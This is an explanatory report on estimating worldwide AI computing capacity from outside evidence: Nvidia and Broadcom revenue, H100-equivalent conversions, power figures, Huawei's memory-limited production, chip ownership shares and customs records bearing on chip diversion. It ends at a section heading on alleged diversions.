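# Measuring AI Computing Capacity from Outside: Sales, Trade, Satellite, Power and Official Data

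## What is measured and who reports it

AI computing capacity is the peak rate of calculation that installed AI chips could deliver, whether or not anyone is using them. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the heavy arithmetic of machine learning. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Companies install them in data centres by the tens of thousands, and the number a company has largely determines what it can train and how many users it can serve. No company, government or international body publishes a full count. The research institute Epoch AI keeps one of the largest public directories of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* estimates that the directory covered 45% of the world's AI compute as of November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%.

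Outsiders use chip makers' accounts, customs records, permits, satellite images, electricity data, official statistics and rental prices to try to infer how much AI computing capacity exists, where it is and how much of it is in use. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions may be useless for the others. Nvidia's revenue helps in estimating how many chips there are in the world, but hardly helps in locating them. A satellite image can show where a building is to within metres, but not who is using the computers inside or what for.

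Utilisation can mean at least four things: the share of racks that contain equipment, of hours that customers rent, of electrical capacity that the site draws, or of peak calculations that the chips perform. In its overview of 99 AI data centres, Epoch AI puts average power draw at 60–80% of capacity. The share of peak calculations performed can be lower, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws power and the customer still pays for it.

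Different users need different measurements. Officials who enforce American limits on chip sales to China need amounts and locations. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without these Washington cannot know how China uses its compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposes looser controls partly because three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Grid planners need to know the megawatts at a given substation in a given year. Investors want to know whether the chips earn enough to justify their cost, since Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of server and network power. Negotiators of an agreement to limit AI development would need to know amount, location and use, possibly from parties with a reason to hide them.

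### From announcement to use

A press report of a "500 MW data centre" may describe a plan or a data centre already in operation. An announcement commits a company to very little. A permit allows it to build, or to run generators, and construction may then start, stall or change in size; Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. A finished building becomes energised when the grid or an on-site power plant can supply it. It has no computing capacity until someone installs chips, which may then sit unused for a while. Large campuses grow building by building, so one site can be at several stages at once.

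Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how a site's capacity figure depends on the stage of construction counted. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a site profile based largely on satellite images, dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the opening of the first building, with 42 MW for its servers and network, to June 2025. A second building had cooling towers by March 2026 but also a crane over its roof, and it started operating in May. A third followed in August, bringing the campus to 170 MW. A fourth already looked structurally complete in June, and the local government announced its completion filing in September. Epoch AI allows three more months for fitting the servers, so it expects the building to start operating in late December and bring the campus to 216 MW. Another building is under construction and should raise the total to 351 MW in early 2028. According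 to an unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have 50 buildings. A journalist writing in November 2026 could correctly give 170 MW as the operating capacity, 216 MW as the total expected in late December, or 351 MW as the total expected in early 2028, but would need to say which.

There is the same gap between chip sales and working capacity. Epoch AI counts chips in *AI Chip Sales*, its database of shipments, once they are ready for installation, and warns that they may take additional time to come online. For its data-centre estimates, it assumes a lag of one quarter. So while shipments keep growing, even a perfect count of chips sold would exceed the number running.

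### The supply chain and its records

A chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre, and each leaves different evidence. A foundry first prints the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Memory makers stack other dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic dies. A packaging plant joins the two on a shared base. The designer, whose name is on the chip, sells it to a server maker or directly to a large customer. After that, the data centre, the chips and the work they do may belong to three separate companies.

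| Step | Examples | Traces it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC, SMIC | Foundry sales; teardowns of finished chips |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, CXMT | Suppliers' and distributors' sales |
| Packaging | TSMC, SPIL | Analysts' estimates of capacity and yield |
| Design and sale | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Huawei | Quarterly revenue, executives' remarks; for Huawei mostly analysts' estimates |
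| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro | Server revenue; customs entries |
| Data-centre owner | Crusoe, Microsoft | Permits, grid applications, visible construction |
| Chip owner | Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | Capital spending; suppliers' remarks about large customers |
| User | OpenAI, Anthropic | Rental deals, where the parties disclose them; technical papers on models |

Evidence from the early steps of production gives an upper limit on the number of chips made. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei still obtained 2.9 million TSMC dies through another company, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910B chips and 1.05 million of the two-die Ascend 910C. The report also estimates that Huawei had 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at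 eight stacks each. Actual output can be lower than either figure, because the scarcer part limits production, packaging failures reduce it further, and stockpiled parts can sit in a warehouse for a year. For 2026, an Epoch AI report on Huawei's production works up from each source of memory to a median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips, half of them a model that probably uses no HBM.

Further along the supply chain, the main danger is counting a chip twice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales estimates cites a 2023 article reporting that servers Nvidia packaged itself made up only about 20% of its data-centre revenue; firms such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest. The same GPU can therefore appear in Nvidia's revenue, in Dell's, and in the capital spending of the company that bought the server.

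Chip ownership is harder to trace than chip sales. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership has to rely on analysts to divide that half among the companies. Who uses the chips is hardest to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often without disclosing which sites they use or what share of them. Papers about finished models are of limited help, since Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware for at least 40% of the top models it examined.

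### Units and conversions

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the H100's peak. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation; chips work faster on shorter numbers. "Dense" excludes sparsity, a mode that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed but that most work cannot use. Nvidia lists 720 PFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second) at 8 bits for its 72-GPU rack, the GB200 NVL72, or 10 per GPU. Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity gives 5, the dense figure that SemiAnalysis gives directly. One GB200 GPU is therefore worth about 2.5 H100e.

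Some authors multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes and call the product total processing performance. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines its H100e this way, with the H100 at about 15,800. For most chips this choice makes little difference, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. But number length matters a great deal for totals in EFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) when nobody states it. Horinger's 81,000 H100e are 160 EFLOPS at 8 bits. China's national target for 2025 was 300 EFLOPS at 32 bits, according to Hanso (2025) in *More Than Meets the AI*, so comparing the two numbers directly would badly overrate the campus.

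Electrical power is the other common measure, and it too comes in versions. IT power is what servers and network equipment can draw. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. The ratio of the two at full load is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), for which Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence. The 99 sites in its overview have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, the larger figure being nearly twice New York City's peak demand. To get from chips to power the institute uses

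IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power includes the power used by the AI chip and by the processors, memory and links inside the server. The factor of 1.14 accounts for switches and other equipment outside the server, and is based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200.

Now suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and its owner fills it with GB200 systems. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, a guide from the cloud company DataCrunch, gives 1,200 W per GPU. Epoch AI's breakdown of data-centre power puts server power at 1.53 times GPU power, or 1,836 W per GPU. The factor of 1.14 raises this to 2,093 W, so the site can hold about 47,800 GPUs.

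SemiAnalysis estimates that a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips draws 559 kW, including networking and storage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. That is 1,456 W per chip. The chip's peak 8-bit speed can be calculated from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei. It reports 6,688 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip, and 4.45 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak speed, which implies a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second.

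| On 100 MW of IT power | Nvidia GB200 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip | 2,093 W | 1,456 W |
| Number of chips | 47,800 | 68,700 |
| H100e per chip | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Total H100e | 121,000 | 52,000 |

Huawei's chips are more numerous but deliver less than half the compute. The 559 kW figure is the least certain number here. If it excludes the equipment covered by the 1.14 factor, the Ascend total would fall to about 46,000 H100e. This seems unlikely, because SemiAnalysis's matching figure for the Nvidia rack, 145 kW, is within 4% of the GB200 value above, which includes the factor. Horinger, which mixes 910Cs with older 910Bs, has about 48,000 H100e per 100 MW, though this is an estimate, not a meter reading.

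The estimated number of GPUs depends almost as much on what the power figure covers as on which chip is used. The site would hold only 34,100 GB200 GPUs if the 100 MW were facility power at a PUE of 1.4, but 83,300 if it were the rated power of the chips alone, which is how Epoch AI states power in its sales database. Chip names also cause errors, because a "GB200" is strictly a module of two GPUs, and an NVL72 rack contains 36 modules. Epoch AI has found that when people in the industry speak of 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

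H100e is a paper rating that ignores memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's less mature software probably keeps its chips' real performance below their rating. Zuo and colleagues, however, measured Huawei chips processing prompts for the DeepSeek-R1 model at 5,655 tokens per second, 90% of a published figure for the H100, against a paper rating of 76%. But this was Huawei's own test, on one model, with software tuned to the machine, and it covered running the model, not training it. The result is a reason to distrust H100e as a forecast of performance on a particular task, but there is still no better measure in general use for adding up different kinds of chips.

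### Judging an indicator

How far readers can rely on a figure, whatever its unit, depends on who reports it and to whom, what the reporting party gains if it is high or low, what consequences that party would face if it were false, how late it arrives, and whether anyone else can check it.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue does well on most of these. The company reports it to shareholders and regulators within weeks of the quarter's end. Nvidia has an incentive to report a high number, but auditors examine the annual accounts and a false figure could bring lawsuits or prosecution. Chip counts lack these safeguards. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped, but Epoch AI points out that he counted the two dies in each GPU separately, so the number comparable with other counts was three million.

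Applicants for an air-quality permit tell a local authority about a data centre's backup generators before they run, so the information is available early, and anyone can read it if the authority puts it online. The filing can differ from what is built, because applicants may ask for more than they need to leave room for growth, and plans change. Elon Musk's posts about the Colossus data centres of his company xAI appear even sooner, but no auditor checks them. Huawei may have reasons to overstate or understate its output, because a high figure impresses customers but may also invite tighter export controls.

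A figure can only be checked against a source that does not depend on it. Epoch AI derives its estimate of xAI's chip holdings from its own analysis of xAI's data centres, so agreement between the two datasets would not confirm either one. Epoch AI leaves out such overlaps when it uses one dataset to inform the other.

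## Chip makers' accounts and shipment estimates

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has sold. To get from dollars to chips, Epoch AI makes the same calculation for each quarter and each type of chip:

GPUs sold = compute revenue × that type's share of revenue ÷ average price per GPU

Only the revenue comes straight from Nvidia's accounts. The share and the price are estimates, and they cause most of the error in the result.

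### The three inputs

Nvidia sells nearly all of its AI chips through its data-centre division. The company splits the division's revenue into compute (GPUs and other server parts) and networking (cables and switches). Epoch AI uses the compute figure.

| Nvidia's fiscal period | Data-centre revenue | Of which compute |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion (estimated) |
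| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Compute revenue includes a small amount from software and cloud rental, about $2 billion in 2024, so the model counts 95–99% of the total as hardware sales.

Nvidia does not regularly publish a breakdown of revenue by type of chip, but its executives comment on the mix when they present results. They said Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Where they say nothing, Epoch AI makes its own assumptions about each chip's share. It sets the share of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, to zero, which adds the L40's revenue to the H100 total.

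Prices are the weakest input. Nvidia has probably not published a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020, and press and analyst reports put the H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some quote the bare GPU and others divide the price of a server by the number of GPUs in it. Epoch AI cites a 2023 SemiAnalysis breakdown that puts the eight GPUs in one server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each, and the whole server at about $34,000 per GPU. Other companies assemble most of the servers, so Nvidia's revenue per GPU should be nearer the lower figure, but nobody outside the company knows how near. The model therefore uses price ranges of $27,000–35,000 for a Hopper GPU in 2023, falling to $22,000–30,000 in 2025, and $33,000–42,000 for a GPU in a GB200 system. Repeating the calculation with prices drawn at random from these ranges gives a range of counts instead of a single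 one.

### Nvidia's own count as a check

Late in 2025 Jensen Huang gave a rare total, saying that four million Hopper GPUs had brought in $100 billion outside China, or $25,000 per GPU. Epoch AI gets a higher average from the accounts, roughly $30,000. It multiplies each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's share to get a total of about $126 billion, which at that average is 4.2 million GPUs, close to Huang's count. At $25,000 per GPU, the same revenue would imply 5 million GPUs, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to four million.

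The extra $26 billion has several possible causes. Huang may have rounded. The estimate of Hopper's share may be too high, or L40 sales may have inflated it, though one analyst expected only $2–3 billion from the L40 in 2023. Nvidia may also have earned some of the money from server parts sold with its GPUs. If server parts explain the gap, the GPU count is unaffected, because they raise both the revenue and the revenue per GPU.

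Huang also gave a figure for Blackwell, equivalent to three million GPUs, so the model can be compared with the company's own numbers for two chip generations. The last row below is converted at the GB200's rate of 2.5 H100e per GPU.

| To October 2025, outside China | Nvidia | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
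| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

This is a good result for a model that relies so heavily on press reports and executives' remarks, but the check is not fully independent. Epoch AI raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's count, which explains some of the agreement on Hopper. It later found that its code had used higher prices for those years than intended, which had lowered its unit estimates. Blackwell is the better test because Epoch AI left the gap there unresolved. It suspects that its Blackwell prices are too high, that cheaper versions of the chip sold better than it assumed, or that it attributed too much revenue to Hopper.

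### What counts as one GPU

Huang's six million Blackwells were dies. He counted two GPUs per chip for Blackwell and its successor Rubin, according to the small print on his slide. By that count, an NVL72 rack contains 144 GPUs. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144 in 2025, then renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, when it went back to counting packages. Each package contains two dies, and each GB200 module contains two packages, so a report of "a million Blackwells" could mean 500,000 GPU packages if the writer counted dies, a million if packages, or two million if modules.

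No American rule requires chip makers to disclose how many units they sell, so Nvidia can choose when to give a count and which unit to use. Epoch AI argues that the head of a listed company would round a sales figure down rather than up. That seems right, but the choice of unit can still make the figure larger. Counting dies doubled Nvidia's headline number, which was accurate because the small print specified the unit.

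Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, discloses more. Its 2025 annual report gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, so Epoch AI can estimate the price from the number of chips instead of the number from the price. It subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, then divides revenue from data-centre products by the remaining 110,232. The implied price of a Siyuan 590 is 58,760 yuan, or about $8,500, just under the 60,000–80,000 yuan that the press had reported. A firm count with an estimated price is more useful for measuring computing capacity than the reverse. The chip's performance is less certain, but at an estimated 0.26 H100e each, the year's sales total only about 29,000 H100e.

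### Google, AMD and Amazon

Google does not report how many TPUs it buys or what it pays for them, but its spending appears in the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its fiscal year 2024. Its executives have said that custom processors make up 65–70% of such revenue and networking chips the rest, which implies $8–8.5 billion from custom processors. Meta, the other main customer, spent $987 million with Broadcom, which is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Epoch AI subtracts Meta's spending to estimate $7–7.5 billion for Google in 2024, and uses similar reasoning to estimate about $12 billion for 2025.

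Dividing by a price is harder than with Nvidia, because Google was the only buyer and there was no market price to report. Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make, from silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The formula is sensitive to the margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would cost Google $10,000 at a margin of 50%, $12,500 at 60% and $14,300 at 65%, all within the range the institute considers plausible. Its median price for the seventh-generation TPU is $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000. The institute must also guess, largely from conversations with experts, how production divides among TPU versions whose prices differ by a factor of four or more. The resulting estimate is roughly two million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, and there is no figure from Google to compare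 it with.

Subtraction is also becoming less reliable as Broadcom gains customers. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, and Google and Anthropic later confirmed the deal. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* covers a call on which Tan described growing shipments of TPUs to Google and Anthropic and of custom chips to OpenAI and Meta. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* adds that OpenAI's first chip began shipping that quarter. Broadcom expects $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the following quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025, so a small mistake about one customer's share now amounts to billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65% in three months, but their total computing power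 doubled because production moved to a more powerful version.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling AI chips on the open market, reports revenue from its AI GPUs and ordinary server processors as a single data-centre figure. It has said that the GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for 2025 Epoch AI has to guess their share. Its guess for the second quarter is 25% to 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue.

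Amazon keeps its Trainium chips and rents them out, so outsiders can't estimate the number of chips by dividing sales revenue by price. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. The following month Amazon wrote that just over 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean that they were running or only that they had arrived. Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI notes that most of its 90% confidence intervals extend only about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

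Epoch AI had used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million Trainium2 chips. To estimate Amazon's total, it assumed that the campuses had 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all those Amazon owned. The midpoints of these ranges put 58% of the total at the two sites. If the campus estimates are right, Amazon's disclosure implies about 74%. The error in the total therefore probably came from the assumptions about chips elsewhere, not from the count at the two sites.

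Analysts who tracked packaging capacity came closer. These AI chips cannot ship until they have gone through TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of CoWoS capacity to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for the year. Epoch AI considers this quite consistent with a total of 1.4 million over two years. Packaging capacity sets an upper limit on deliveries, but packaging happens somewhat earlier than delivery because finished packages still have to go into servers.

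### Huawei and the limits set by components

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on other analysts, whose estimates differ widely. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and the investment research firm Bernstein expected 700,000. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives 805,000, of which 653,000 were the more powerful 910C. Epoch AI settles on about 800,000, or 530,000 H100e, because SemiAnalysis published far more detail than the others. It suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China. The Council on Foreign Relations, in its own forecast, treated 800,000 as an extreme case and as twice the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its figure of 805,000 in September 2025.

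Because there is so little agreement about output, the main evidence is the supply of parts, and estimates depend on which part is considered. Patel and colleagues estimate that China's leading foundry, SMIC, would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If logic dies were the only limit, Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026. But they expect the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about two million stacks of HBM that year, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The two limits differ by a factor of nearly 20.

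Epoch AI starts from memory and also counts what Huawei had in storage. The 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect at the end of 2024 held 16 GB each. The institute assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that one chip in five fails in packaging. It subtracts the memory in about 300,000 chips of the 910B model (64 GB each) and 610,000 of the 910C (128 GB each) that Huawei had already made:

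- Huawei's stock: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB
- Already used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB
- Left for 2026: 45 million GB, and 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = 280,000 chips

This is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small change in either can change it a lot. If Huawei had received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it would have enough left for 150,000 chips. At 90%, it would have enough for 410,000.

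The other sources of memory bring the estimate for 2026 to 1.5 million chips:

| Memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |
| Slower memory, probably not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |

The two firms' estimates for chips using Chinese-made HBM are close, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000, but this is partly coincidental because the newer estimate counts 950DTs, which have 96 GB of memory each, while the older one counts 910Cs, which have 128 GB. Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of the year, and that turning a raw wafer into a finished chip takes five months. These two assumptions cut the domestic figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The estimates of smuggled HBM are even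 less certain. They are based on unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, converted at an assumed $15 per GB, and the institute calls them highly speculative.

The main difference is the 950PR, which Huawei designed around slower memory after Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models. The chip is meant for the stage when a model processes its prompt, which needs more calculation and less memory traffic than generating the answer. A limit on one component no longer applies if the designer stops using that component.

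The figure of 750,000 units for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans, again not from a memory calculation. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. Because half the total is itself a reported Huawei plan, the match supports the estimate less than it appears to. Errors of this size would not overturn the broader comparison with Nvidia. The estimate equals 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in the same year, and even the extremes of its confidence intervals raise Huawei's share to only 6%.

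### Who owns the chips

Nvidia often sells to server makers, so it is hard to tell from its direct customers who ends up with the chips. Nvidia uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate that the largest cloud companies account for half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts divide that half among the companies, and Epoch AI checks their division against each company's capital spending. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

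Capital spending led to one of the main corrections. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% in 2024. Had that share stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was expanding quickly for AI, so Epoch AI raised it. A smaller correction allows for bulk discounts. If large buyers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar does, by a factor of

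(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and a discount of 5–10%, this is 1.03 to 1.06.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, can be measured more directly. It disclosed 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. The increase of 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW works out to 1,472 W per GPU, within about 1% of what Epoch AI calculates for an H100 from the server's specifications. In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power, which reached 850 MW. Epoch AI infers from this and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of the year. If customers had rented them for 80% of the hours at $2–3 an hour, CoreWeave's 2025 revenue would have been $4.93 billion, close to the actual $5.1 billion. Including chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed brings Epoch AI's total to about 850,000 H100e.

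The five big cloud companies, xAI, CoreWeave and known sales to China account for roughly three-quarters of Nvidia's computing capacity, and the rest has no named owner. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies may hold most of it. Some belongs to projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", which national governments promote but companies usually own. These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Some may also be in China, where smugglers have taken chips that do not appear in official sales figures. The capacity figures exclude Nvidia's own stock of unsold and undelivered goods, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

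Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of a world total of about 20 million H100e across all chip makers, their share is about 14.2 million. Adding 550,000 for xAI and 850,000 for CoreWeave brings the capacity with a named corporate owner to about 15.6 million H100e and leaves about 4.4 million. Huawei's chips and Nvidia's official sales to China account for about 1.1 million of the remainder. All these figures are amounts of computing capacity in H100e, not numbers of chips.

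### The global total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100e. The chips alone would draw over 10 GW, and the data centres around them roughly twice that. Epoch AI has since raised the total to about 20 million H100e, with more than 10 million of it sold in 2025. Some of the increase probably reflects newer data, since the first model used Nvidia revenue data that ended in October 2025.

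The figure of twenty million counts deliveries since 2022 at the earliest, and since 2024 for some makers. It includes chips that were still waiting for installation and chips that owners have since retired. It omits chips designed by Microsoft, Meta, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these add up to less than 10% of the world total, but says it bases this partly on general knowledge of the industry. Meta has said that it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

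Any total for the end of 2025 is far out of date. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, sales in 2026 would exceed 25 million H100e and bring the cumulative total to more than 45 million by December. The institute's forecast of 23 million H100e from Nvidia alone is in line with this, but it depends on Rubin arriving on time. If all 5.9 million GPUs in that forecast were Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, they would provide only about 15 million H100e. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of the quarter that ended in July 2026.

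## Customs data and investigations of diverted chips

Most AI chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data centre, and a customs office records each crossing. Governments publish monthly totals from these records, and for some countries data companies also sell details of individual shipments.

### What a customs record contains

A customs declaration normally gives a product code, a value, a weight or quantity, a country of origin and a country of destination. The first six digits of the code come from the Harmonized System, a classification that nearly all countries use, which has no code for AI chips. A processor on its own usually goes under 8542.31, together with processors for phones and cars. A finished AI server usually goes under 8471.50, together with ordinary servers, and a circuit board with GPUs on it often goes under 8473.30, the code for computer parts.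 Countries can add digits to make finer distinctions, but they do so in different ways, so it is hard to follow one product across several borders.

The countries listed in customs records can also mislead. Origin usually means the place where a manufacturer last changed the product substantially, so a GPU that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan does not count as American. Destination is the country the exporter declares when the goods leave. If the buyer later sends them to another country, that shipment produces a separate record, and the published totals do not link the two.

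Value and weight together can help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. At the $34,000 per GPU in SemiAnalysis's breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server costs $272,000, and it weighs about 130 kg. Suppose an ordinary server costs $10,000 and weighs 25 kg, and a country's imports under the server code total $1 billion and 1,000 tonnes in a month. The only mix that fits both totals is about 2,700 AI servers and 25,800 ordinary ones. But if ordinary servers cost $15,000, the number of AI servers falls to about 2,100. The customs totals do not show which price is right, and real imports include many more than two kinds of machine.

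Trade between Taiwan and Malaysia is especially hard to interpret. Taiwanese companies make most of Nvidia's chips and many of the servers, while Malaysia has new data centres and an old electronics industry that assembles goods for export. A rise in Taiwanese server exports to Malaysia could therefore mean more Malaysian computing capacity, more assembly work, or diversion, which is the movement of export-controlled chips to a place or user without the necessary licence. Malaysia's trade records can help distinguish between these, but two countries' figures for the same trade rarely match. Import values usually include freight and insurance, unlike export values, and goods in transit may appear in only one country's statistics.

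Customs data have worked better for sanctioned trade with Russia. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Nikkei Asia analysis which found that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022. It also cites a US Senate subcommittee, which found enormous increases in imports from American chip firms by Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan after the invasion of Ukraine. A jump is easy to see in such small economies, but a few billion dollars' worth of diverted servers would stand out much less in Malaysia and Singapore because they have so much ordinary electronics trade.

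### Where Nvidia's customers are

Nvidia also reports its revenue by country. Until 2025 it used the billing location, meaning the place to which it addressed the invoice. It then switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. For the year to January 2025, Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* has the billing figures and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* has the headquarters figures.

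| Year to January 2025 | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market by billing location. When sales are grouped by customers' headquarters instead, Singapore is included in a remainder of $4.4 billion, so at least $19.3 billion of the Singapore invoices went to companies based elsewhere.

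TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports a statement by Singaporean minister Tan See Leng that products physically delivered to the country accounted for under 1% of Nvidia's revenue. He explained that global companies often centralise their billing. If his figure applies to the whole year, Singapore received less than $1.3 billion of goods, and the billing figure overstated chip shipments there by a factor of at least 18.

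Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue in the table above is a share of billing, and almost none of those goods went to Singapore. Grunewald and Fist treat the figure as exports to Singapore and use it as evidence of diversion. They argue that Singapore and its neighbours were unlikely to need so many chips, since Southeast Asia had produced fewer AI companies than Germany. That argument fails because it misreads the figure, though a customer with a Singapore billing address could still divert chips. Early in 2025, the Singapore authorities arrested three people on suspicion of misrepresenting the final destination of AI servers worth $390 million, which had gone to Malaysia.

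Revenue figures based on customers' headquarters come closer to showing who controls the chips, but Nvidia's customer is often a server maker. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. The *2026 Annual Report* estimates that 76% of the data-centre portion came from end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves at most about $10 billion for the rest of the world. Nvidia said it switched to headquarters because they better represent the geography of its revenue. That is probably true, but outsiders can no longer see the Singapore figure.

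### Alleged diversions

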